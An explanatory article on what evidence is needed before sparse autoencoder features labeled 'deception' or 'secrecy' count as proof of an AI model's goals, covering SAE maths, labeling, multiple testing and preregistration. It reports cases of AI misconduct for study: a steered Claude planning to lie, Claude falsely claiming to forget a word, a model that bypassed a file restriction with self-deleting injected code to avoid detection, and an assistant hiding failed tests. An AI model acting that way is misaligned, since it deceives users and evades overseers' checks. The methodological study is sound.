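# Reporting standards for claims about AI models' goals based on sparse autoencoder features

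## What features are and how they came to be cited as evidence of motives

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns input into output, using the numbers inside the network as well as its output. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks those numbers into ingredients called features, a few at a time. Many features seem to match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code, flattery or a secret.

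AI developers now mention sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in their safety documents, and some readers take a feature labeled "deception" or "strategic manipulation" as evidence of the model's goals. A goal claim states that a model pursues some end. This is much stronger than claiming that the model represents a concept, which is the most an SAE can support by itself.

### From activations to features

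A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. A single number rarely means anything to a person because each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained when it announced its best-known SAE study. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model fits in more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

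An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, which is the full set of features the SAE has learned:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. Negative results become zero, and a feature at zero is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $b$:

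$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make a loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations. With every direction scaled to length 1, the loss for one activation is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the features fail to reproduce. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, and there would be little reason to expect any one of them to mean something.

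To illustrate the two terms, suppose activations are only four numbers long, the constant $b$ is zero, and the model has just read "I won't tell her". The activation is (3.1, 5.4, 2.0, 2.3), and three features are on.

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Negation | 2.5 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 1.5, 0, 2) |
| Secrecy | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
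| Sum | 9.5 | | (3, 5.5, 2, 2) |

The sum differs from the activation by (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.3), which gives a squared error of 0.11. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 9.5 and the loss is 9.61. Dropping the negation feature would lower the penalty by 2.5 but raise the error to 7.26, for a loss of 14.26, so the feature stays. Adding a fourth feature to account for the remaining 0.3 would cut the error to 0.02 but add 0.3 to the penalty. The loss would rise to 9.82, so the 0.3 stays unexplained.

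The same arithmetic also leads SAEs to understate feature strengths, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Lowering the secrecy feature from 2 to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the error but takes 0.5 off the penalty, so training favors 1.5 even though 2 was correct. Some newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features per token, one of several variants that Barez and colleagues describe. The value an SAE assigns to "secrecy" therefore depends partly on the training method, and readers need to know which method the researchers used.

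### Where the labels come from

An SAE outputs something like "feature 268551, strength 2", and somebody has to supply the word "secrecy". The calculation does not use any of the words in the left-hand column of the table.

The usual way to label a feature is to run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, pick out the passages where the feature activates most strongly, highlight the tokens on which it activates, and write down what the passages seem to have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features, but labeling millions requires a language model. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that collect highly activating inputs and infer a concept from them.

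A label is a guess about a feature, based on the cases where the feature is strongest, and it may not fit weaker cases. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study behind Anthropic's announcement, found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fires almost only on references to the bridge when it is strong, but also on other San Francisco landmarks when it is weak. They took their example passages from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, neither of which includes the conversations between a user and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. A label made this way describes what a feature does on web pages, film subtitles and forum posts. A claim about the model's goals depends on whether the label also holds when the model is talking to a user, which has to be checked separately.

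### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

*Scaling Monosemanticity* set the pattern for most later discussion of deception features. Anthropic published it on its own site on May 21, 2024, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The same team had earlier worked with a single-layer toy model. In this paper, it tested whether SAEs would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

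The researchers took activations from halfway through the network, partly because this took less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, usually called 1M, 4M and 34M. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The SAEs left part of every activation unexplained and had no feature for many concepts the model had clearly learned. Still, the method scaled, and the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had trained only on text.

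The team could not look through all 34 million features, so they searched for relevant ones. Their main strategy was to write a sentence about the concept of interest, run it through the model, and see which features fired most strongly on the relevant words. Because the strongest features often track punctuation or single words, the team also used sets of prompts, keeping features that fired on all of them and discarding those that also fired on contrasting "negative" prompts. They had Claude write some of the prompts, in one case asking it for examples of AIs pretending to be good. Automatically generated labels let them see quickly what each candidate feature might represent. They also looked at the neighbors of interesting features, and at features with a large estimated effect on the model's next word.

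Running prompts about a chosen topic and seeing which features fire is a sensible way to find features, but a poor way to learn how common or important they are. In a dictionary of millions of features, a prompt about betrayal will very probably turn up one that fires on betrayal. A team that had looked for generosity would presumably have listed generosity features instead.

Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages drawn from the 20 that activated it most. For some features they also demonstrated steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs to see how its behavior changes. At every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature's strength in the reconstruction to a chosen value, added the unchanged error back, and ran the rest of the model on the result. Four of the features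 became well known.

| Feature | Dictionary | What the printed passages are about | Steering demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1M | Flattery of rulers and masters, including a toast to the emperor Nero | At 5 times its maximum, Claude calls a user a genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M | Covert operations, secret court orders, giving under a pseudonym | At 5 times its maximum, Claude plans in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret |
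| Treacherous turns | 34M | A company takeover, a platform that adds advertising once it dominates, a prosecutor who may go back on a promise | None printed |
| Biding time / hiding strength | 34M | Waiting years for revenge, an army too weak to strike yet | None printed |

These are showcase features, chosen because their labels and examples are striking. One is labeled "treacherous turn", a term used in writing on AI risk for the moment when a system that behaved well while it was weak starts acting on other aims once it is strong. None of the five passages printed for this feature concerns AI. The appendix, where Claude wrote most of the descriptions, describes the same feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. Both descriptions fit the passages, but only "treacherous turn" suggests that an AI is carrying out a plan.

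The headings are also loose. A feature for expressions of empathy like "yeah, me too" is listed under sycophancy in the main text but under "Deception and social manipulation" in the appendix. The appendix heading also includes a feature for text that expresses an opinion. A reader who took all ten entries under that heading to be deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet would be including these two.

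The steering demonstrations are better evidence than the labels, since they show that a direction can push the model's output toward the concept. But the demonstrations are selected, and Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required setting a feature outside the range of values they had observed for it. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and at around 100 times the model tended to break down and repeat a single token. If a model plans to lie when its secrecy feature is set to five times the natural maximum, that is little evidence of how often it lies when the feature is left alone.

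In one case the study examined an untruth that Claude produced without steering. Asked to "forget" a word, which its architecture does not allow, the model replied that it had done so. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Fixing this feature at twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The team remarked that they might not have predicted the conflict feature. SAEs are useful for exploration because they can reveal such unexpected features, but this also means that the features involved in a model's untruths may not be labeled "deception".

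### What the researchers themselves warned

In their introduction, Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world, and they advised against reading too much into the existence of the features. They later added that the features' existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model trained on a broad sample of human writing has read many stories about betrayal, sycophancy and killer robots, so it would be surprising if it had no features for them. They also wrote that the features "seem *plausibly* useful for safety", but that the work had not shown that any actually were.

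The researchers repeated the warning for the result that readers may be most tempted to over-interpret. They asked the model questions about itself, such as how it felt or what was going on in its head, and filtered out features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, people who say they are fine without meaning it, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers wrote that none of this implies malicious goals. They suggested that a model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless.

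In its public announcement, Anthropic likewise said that the presence of the flattery feature meant Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be.

People repeated the labels more often than the caveats. By February 2026, SAE features had moved from research papers into a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's tested capabilities and safety. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed them among the practical tools of its alignment assessment, which checks for unwanted behavior. Two months later Jack Lindsey, who had also worked on the 2024 study, described on social media what Anthropic had seen inside a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* told readers that the research showed AI can hide intent.

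One episode in that coverage shows what work the labels do. The model had got around a file restriction by injecting code into a configuration file, and had written the code so that it would remove itself afterward. The model's own explanation was that this kept the record of file changes clean. Anthropic's internal tools pointed to concealment, and one reading of the model's state was "cleanup to avoid detection". Anyone could see what the model had done without looking inside it. The internal reading mattered only for the question of why, and for that question there was no obvious outside check. (Lindsey did stress that the most alarming examples came from early versions of the model.)

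The difficulty is general. Suppose the secrecy feature is active while a model answers a user. The user may have asked for help with a surprise party, or the model may be writing a spy story, summarizing a privacy law, or declining to give out a password. The model may also be hiding something from the user, possibly because an operator told it to keep a document confidential. The feature could be active in all of these cases, and most of them involve no goal of the model's own.

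### What a report would have to contain

No standards body or regulator appears to have adopted rules on what a report should contain before such a feature counts as evidence of a goal. In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. They pointed to other fields that do have one, such as biology, where the MIAME rules set out the minimum a report on a gene-expression experiment must include. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed selected examples, missing baselines and unreported failures as common problems. They proposed an evaluation framework, which they called a starting point.

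The requirements therefore have to come from research practice, where researchers agree on a fair amount. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, sets different evidence requirements for different kinds of claims. A claim about what a feature means requires fresh contrasting examples and a test that distinguishes the feature from its neighbors. A claim that the feature predicts or controls behavior requires fair comparisons with other methods, and a claim that it is part of a mechanism requires evidence from the model as it runs unmodified. A claim about a model's goals requires at least this last kind of evidence, because a goal that appears only under steering is hardly the model's own.

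In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions it rests on, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary matches the model's own concepts, that each feature stands for a single concept, and that no causally important feature is missing. Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. They chose the papers by hand and a single person did the coding, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But the ten included *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study most people have in mind when they speak of deception features.

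Put together, and applied to goals, these demands come to seven things that a report should give its readers:

- the exact claim, with the list of concepts the researchers meant to look for, dated before they looked;
- how often the label is right on randomly chosen passages where the feature fires, and how often the feature fires when the labeled thing is there;
- how much of the model's activity the dictionary captures, and which of the listed concepts have no feature at all;
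- results of the same analysis on random features, on simpler methods, and on control models known to have or to lack the goal;
- what happens to the behavior in question when researchers turn the feature down as well as up, at strengths the model reaches on its own;
- whether investigators using the same method can find a hidden goal in a test model without being told what it is;
- the searches that found nothing.

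Lan and colleagues caution that a checklist can give a false sense of rigor, and a weak study could satisfy all seven items. The list is more useful for identifying what a report lacks. If a report leaves out the second item, for instance, readers can't tell whether the feature labeled "deception" fires mostly on deception or on detective novels.

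## Stating the claim and fixing the concept list before looking

Researchers reporting on a feature labeled "deception" can make several claims that sound alike but need very different evidence. They should choose one before they examine the data, because the choice determines which results would count against the claim.

### Four claims about one feature

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes tells users that its work is finished without mentioning that a test failed. Researchers look inside the model and find that a feature labeled "deception" is active during some of these reports. They could then make any of four claims:

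- a representation claim: the model represents the concept of deception;
- a conduct claim: the feature fires when the assistant itself misleads someone, and not just when a conversation is about deception;
- an effect claim: the feature influences what the assistant does, so turning it down would make the reports more truthful;
- a goal claim: the assistant pursues some end across situations, such as avoiding correction, and misleads users because that serves the end.

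These claims form a series of steps, and evidence for one does not carry over to the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to describe a similar series for interpretability in general. They distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. In human vision, for instance, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize the object.

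To show that a feature tracks deceptive behavior rather than the topic of deception, researchers need passages that contain one without the other. One example is an assistant's accurate summary of a fraud trial, which discusses deception but doesn't deceive anyone. Another is a note on code formatting that never mentions deception but misleads the user by leaving out a failed test. If the feature fires on the summary but not on the note, it tracks the topic.

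A feature can also track conduct without causing it. For example, it might fire when the user has asked for something impossible, which is also when the assistant tends to cover up. Such a feature might help predict cover-ups, but turning it down would not prevent them. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a failure of this general kind. In its experiment, Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it lied about its secret role. The researchers searched the automatically generated labels for features related to deception and set those features to their lowest values, but the model went on lying. They suggest that either the labels were inaccurate or the SAE had missed whatever produces strategic lies. In either case, they could infer little about the model's conduct from the word "deception" in a label.

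Hu and colleagues point out that even when turning a feature down changes behavior, the effect may fit several explanations of what the feature does. Turning down the "deception" feature might make the assistant more truthful, or it might just make the assistant write longer reports, which happen to mention the failed test.

A claim about a goal goes further still, because it covers untested situations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interventions support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behavior over a set of prompts. It regards claims about what the model would have done on a given prompt, under an edit that nobody made, as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can derive predictions from the supposed goal, but they need to test these on the model's behavior, because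 reading a feature can't replace such tests. For example, if the assistant wants to avoid correction, it should also hide mistakes in spreadsheets and emails when admitting them would lead to correction, and admit them freely when nothing would follow.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four basic ways interpretability findings fail, one of which is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Labels make this mistake easy. The *Case Study* on Mechanistic Validity, a website that grades interpretability findings against criteria from several sciences, notes that a label like "deception" implies a broad, abstract concept. The usual evidence supports only the claim that one direction in one layer activates on certain inputs.

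A simple safeguard is to write the claim as a single sentence that names the model version, the layer, the dictionary, the situation and the comparison. "The model has deceptive tendencies" does not meet this standard. "When a test has failed, this feature fires more often in reports that omit the failure than in reports that mention it" would meet it once the researchers add the technical details. A reader can see at once that this second sentence is a conduct claim, not a goal claim.

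### What counts as evidence for each claim

The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* grades evidence separately for four uses of a feature. In slightly simplified wording, its criteria are these:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: what the feature means | A label based only on selected passages that activate the feature | The label predicts whether the feature fires on new passages, both with and without the concept | The label survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
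| Prediction: the feature forecasts or diagnoses an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good predictions in new settings, with equal supervision for rival methods and checks for confounding and leaked answers |
| Mechanism: the model uses the feature in its computation | The feature is active alongside others, or behavior changes in a test without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Tests that vary the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error and examine alternative pathways |
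| Control: editing the feature is a good way to change behavior | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Comparison with equally well-chosen alternatives, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A representation claim needs the evidence in the description row. A conduct claim needs the evidence for prediction, with the model's own replies as the data. An effect claim can be about either mechanism or control. The survey distinguishes the two, which matters because an edit can change the output through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs unmodified. Such an edit is useful for control but doesn't show how the model normally produces the behavior.

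The table has no row for goals. A claim about a model's goals based on features would need strong evidence of both prediction and mechanism, plus the behavioral tests described above.

By these standards, the showcase features of 2024 do not get far. The passages behind the label "treacherous turn" are weak evidence even for a description, and the steering demonstration with the secrecy feature is weak evidence for control. (The survey's grades apply to particular claims, and a paper with weak evidence for one claim may have strong evidence for another.)

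The survey also discusses a case similar to the deception problem. Some researchers had identified features that are active while a model reasons, and others tested these features by inserting cue phrases into text and by rewording passages without changing their meaning. The survey concludes that activation patterns alone do not establish abstract reasoning, since a feature may respond to a phrase rather than to the reasoning it usually accompanies. A "deception" feature might likewise respond to phrases such as "to be honest" or "between you and me".

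### How many hits chance alone produces

Suppose researchers check every feature in the dictionary for a difference between reports that omit a failed test and reports that mention it. For each feature, they compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature were unrelated to the omission. Even if every feature were unrelated to it, about 1% would have p-values below 0.01.

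| Features tested | Expected chance hits at a 1% threshold | Bonferroni threshold for a 5% overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.00000005 |
| 20, chosen in advance | 0.2 | 0.0025 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, which gives a per-test threshold of 0.05 / 1,000,000 in the first case and 0.05 / 20 in the second. This keeps the probability of any false hit at 5% or less.

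Feature labels make the 10,000 chance hits more misleading. If one feature in a thousand has a sinister label, about ten of the chance hits will have one, and a team that reads through the list will notice those ten. The true number of hits may be lower, because a feature that never fires in the sample can't pass the test. But a larger dictionary would produce more, and the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet would produce about 336,000 chance hits.

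Testing every feature and applying the strict threshold is legitimate, but it takes more data. For an 80% chance of detecting the same difference, the team testing a million features needs more than two and a half times as many reports as the team testing 20.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found parts of the brain that seemed to respond. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlates many summaries of the activations with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations pass the 5% significance threshold.

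Bonferroni is strict, and some researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. Enkhbayar (2025) did this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* for features related to sentiment in a small model, Pythia-70M. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature that mimics its correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as a hit only if its measured link to the outcome is stronger than its copy's by a large enough margin. With the rate set at 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 features, of which about 13 would be false on average if its assumptions held.

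The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar first cut the dictionary from 32,768 features to the 512 most active. This cut could easily have removed a feature for something as rare as strategic lying.

None of these corrections accounts for real differences that have mundane explanations. If reports that omit a failed test are also shorter, a feature that responds to brief summaries will pass any threshold given enough data. The researchers have to match the two sets of reports for length and subject, and decide how to do so before seeing which features stand out.

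### Writing the plan

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and analysis plans, with a time stamp, before examining the data. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, offer lists of questions for different kinds of language research, covering hypotheses, measurements, data and analysis. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, use a form with two parts. Researchers complete one before they train a model and the other before they test it. Adapted to features, the plan for the coding assistant might look like this:

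| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a test has failed, features matched to the listed concepts fire more often in reports that omit the failure than in reports that mention it. |
| Concepts and near-synonyms | Ten concepts, including concealment (hiding, covering up, withholding), deception (lying, misleading, feigning) and evading oversight (avoiding detection, disabling logs). Privacy, surprises and spy fiction do not count. |
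| Matching rule | For each concept, write 100 sentences that express it and 100 similar ones that do not. Take the two features that best separate the sets. If neither sorts at least 80% of the sentences correctly, record that the concept has no feature. |
| Datasets | 2,000 reports for exploration. For confirmation, 1,000 reports on new tasks, generated after the date of the plan. Two people who cannot see the features mark which reports omit a failure. |
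| Thresholds | A feature is on if it exceeds the strength it reaches in only 1% of ordinary reports. It passes if p is below 0.0025 and it is on at least twice as often in reports that omit the failure. |
| Refuting result | No feature passes, or the ones that pass are on just as often in truthful reports about other people's deception. |
| Custody | An outside registry holds the time-stamped copy, which stays private until publication. |

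The near-synonyms matter because a dictionary may have no feature labeled "deception" but several labeled "misleading statements" or "pretending". Researchers who add these words after an unsuccessful search are running new tests without counting them. The exclusions matter just as much because, without them, a feature for confidential documents could later be accepted as a feature for concealment.

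The matching rule in the example uses the features' behavior and ignores their labels. Searching the labels is quicker, but it depends on descriptions that perhaps no one has checked, as in *The Secret Agenda*. With either method, researchers should write the concept list before they browse the dictionary. Otherwise they will tend to list concepts they already know are there.

Fixing the list of features isn't enough if the team can still choose how to analyze them. Suppose the team has 20 features and can measure each one by its maximum activation, its average activation or the share of tokens on which it fires, using any of four thresholds and five subsets of the data. That makes 20 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 possible tests, and at the 1% level about 12 will be significant by chance.

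Hofman and colleagues give an example of how much analysis choices can affect a result. Researchers can predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts, mainly because so few posts do. With the same data, they can explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. A team that tried both analyses could report only the first result. According to Mechanistic Validity, researchers typically choose the strength at which a feature counts as "on" only after seeing the data, which allows the same kind of selection.

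The plan should also fix the sample size, so that nobody keeps collecting data until the result looks right. Alternatively, it can specify a test designed for early stopping. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) describes one that lets researchers stop at any point without raising the false positive rate and also controls false discoveries across a large dictionary.

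People most often leave out the refuting result. Mechanistic Validity observes that most papers on SAE features state no result that would disprove the label. Checking whether a "deception" feature fires on deceptive text would be circular, because the feature got its label from such text. Mechanistic Validity suggests two better conditions for rejecting the label: steering with the feature does not increase deceptive output, or a second SAE, trained from a different random start, has no similar feature. The refuting result has to fit the claim, so for the conduct claim in the example, it would be finding no difference in new reports.

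Sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted time-stamp research plans and let researchers keep them private until they finish, so a developer can register a plan without revealing anything about an unreleased model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a time stamp can't prevent fraud, since a dishonest team could register several plans and show only the one that worked. A developer can reduce suspicion of this by registering every plan with the same outside body and letting that body disclose the total.

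Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept departures from the plan if the final report lists and explains them. The second part of the form by Hofman and colleagues has a question for reporting such departures.

### Is preregistration worth the trouble?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue for preregistration mainly by distinguishing exploratory research, which looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests them. When a paper blurs the two, readers can't tell whether a striking result was a successful prediction or the best of many attempts. Preregistration was rare in the field at the time. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, found four papers that mentioned it.

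The reply came in the form of a dialogue. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, let two invented philosophers argue the matter. Their skeptic's main objections are these:

- Much good work starts from curiosity about a model. The researchers could not have listed their findings in advance, and a rule that favors tested predictions would discourage such work.
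- Most studies reuse existing datasets, so researchers can look at the data first and "predict" what they saw.
- People who have put a prediction on record may work harder to rescue it, which would make selective analysis more common.
- Registration takes time, and mistakes in this field are usually cheap and quickly corrected.

Some of these objections are weaker against the plan described here. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers must approve each plan before the work starts, but researchers can write a time-stamped document in an afternoon. Reused data also matters less when the subject is a language model, because researchers can have it produce a thousand new reports after they register. The worry that researchers will rescue failed predictions is harder to dismiss, but if the plan names the result that would refute the claim, readers can at least see the rescue attempt.

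Preregistration is worth the extra work for claims about a model's goals. Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring it only where tolerance for error is low, and they consider it less urgent where replication is easy and false positives do little harm. Neither condition holds for a claim about the goals of a commercial model. Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's activations, so they can't repeat the analysis. A false claim could discredit a safe system or help an unsafe one reach users.

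The remaining objection, that finding features is exploratory by nature, has good support. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review evidence that SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting or steering concepts chosen beforehand. They argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The internal-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was one such find. A team that examined only the concepts on its list would lose the tool's main advantage.

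### Exploring on one sample and testing on another

Researchers can keep that advantage by splitting the data. They search one sample freely, write down the features they want to test, and then test them once on a sample nobody has examined.

To see why the second sample has to be new, suppose none of a million features has any connection to the behavior, and the team picks the 20 with the lowest p-values. By chance, the 20th lowest p-value will be around 20 / 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If the team applies the threshold for 20 tests, 0.0025, to the same data, all 20 features will pass. On new data, an average of 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 features will pass.

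Researchers can therefore add features they find during the search to the preregistered list, provided they fix the total number before opening the second sample. For the coding assistant, the team might reserve 12 places for features matched to listed concepts and 8 for unexpected features. The report should label the two groups, because finding a concept that researchers named in advance is better evidence for their theory than finding one they hadn't predicted.

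Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) followed a procedure of this type in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, though they studied texts rather than a model's goals. They used SAE features to propose what makes headlines popular, what separates Republican from Democratic speeches, and what predicts restaurant ratings. Of their 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods they tried. SAEs did well as a source of hypotheses, but a quarter of the hypotheses still failed the significance test.

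The failure rate can be much higher when the test concerns the model's workings. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its data to train SAEs on small Pythia models, 20% to decide which next word each feature was associated with, and the last 20% to test the association. The test was to remove the feature and check whether the model got worse at predicting that word in particular. Among strongly associated features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity, so the associations were clearly informative even though more than half failed the test. The concepts were single words, which are far easier to define than deception.

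A divided sample works only if researchers don't use the second part before the final test. Hofman and colleagues tried their form on six doctoral students, who used it when predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to their choices. When asked what they would do if the final test went badly, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but they had just had the form's purpose explained to them. It is safer for someone outside the team to hold the second part and release it only after receiving the final list of features.

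Naming the stages of testing can help readers keep track of which tests each feature has passed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper, calls a feature a "candidate" if it is associated with a concept in the development data, "validated" if it also passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if interventions also have the expected effect. Under that convention, most of the deception features reported in the news would be candidates.

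## Measuring whether the label is right on random samples

Calling a feature "deception" implies that it should fire whenever deception is present, and only then. Researchers can test both parts of this claim by reading texts, but the result depends heavily on which texts they read.

### Why the strongest examples flatter a label

A feature's label usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, so the label is most likely to fit those passages. To see how the fit changes with activation strength, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 (the passage has nothing to do with the label) to 3 (it matches cleanly). Strong activations matched the labels well, but weak ones matched less well. For instance, the feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes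 to use for particular mechanical parts. The team chose these four features because their meanings were easy to state, so the label for a feature as abstract as deception could well fit worse.

The researchers were not very worried about this, because the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. But weak activations can far outnumber strong ones, and a report that a feature "was active" during some incident may not say how strongly. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" fires on 10,000 passages, and careful readers have judged all of them:

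| Strength, as a share of the maximum | Passages | Share with deception | Passages with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| 50–75% | 400 | 80% | 320 |
| 25–50% | 1,500 | 40% | 600 |
| 0–25% | 8,000 | 10% | 800 |
| All | 10,000 | 18% | 1,815 |

Deception appears in 18% of all the passages, but someone who reads the top 20 will find it in about 19 of them. Reading 50 passages from each of the four bands and averaging the results gives 56%. To get the correct figure from a banded sample, researchers have to weight each band's result by the number of passages in that band.

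Writing the label from a wider range of examples helps only partly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), labels based on the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed to cover the weaker activations, while labels based on examples from the whole range tended to be too broad. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have revealed this difference.

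A label can also be too broad even for the strong activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score on a common automated test because the word is there whenever the feature fires, but the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of "stop".

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. One feature was labeled as being about web development, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled as being for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to demonstrate the paper's own labeling method, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. *Building Auditable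 AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough indication of that. In an informal check, its researchers had language models turn some of their feature labels into text-search patterns, then compared the matches with the feature's activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Labels about deception would presumably be harder to check, since no search pattern can find deception.

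### Drawing the sample

Take the coding assistant that sometimes leaves failed tests out of its reports. To check a feature labeled "deception" on its transcripts, researchers might collect four groups of texts:

| Texts | How to find them | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 where the feature fires | At random, 50 from each of four bands of strength | How often the label is right |
| 200 where the feature is silent | At random | Whether the feature misses anything common |
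| 100 in which the assistant deceives the user | By some method that does not use the feature | How often the feature catches deception |
| 150 hard negatives | 50 each of fiction, news and instructions about deception | What sets off false alarms |

Recent papers follow similar procedures, but with fewer texts per feature because they test many features automatically. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used ten texts from each tenth of the activation range and 100 texts where the feature did not fire. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used five texts from each of four activation bands, ten texts where the feature did not fire and ten near misses, and reported results for each band. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added as many as 50 texts where the feature did not fire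 but a similar feature did.

About twenty texts may be enough to compare labeling methods across many features, but they are too few for a serious claim about one feature. A label that is right 86% of the time will still get a perfect score on 20 random texts about one time in 20. If half of 100 random texts fit the label, the true figure is probably between 40% and 60%.

Raters should not know where the feature fired. Someone who knows that the label is "deception" and sees the word "confidential" highlighted in a passage will tend to find a connection between the two. The researchers should shuffle the four groups together, remove all highlighting, and have at least two people judge each text independently against a written definition. They should also report how often the raters agreed.

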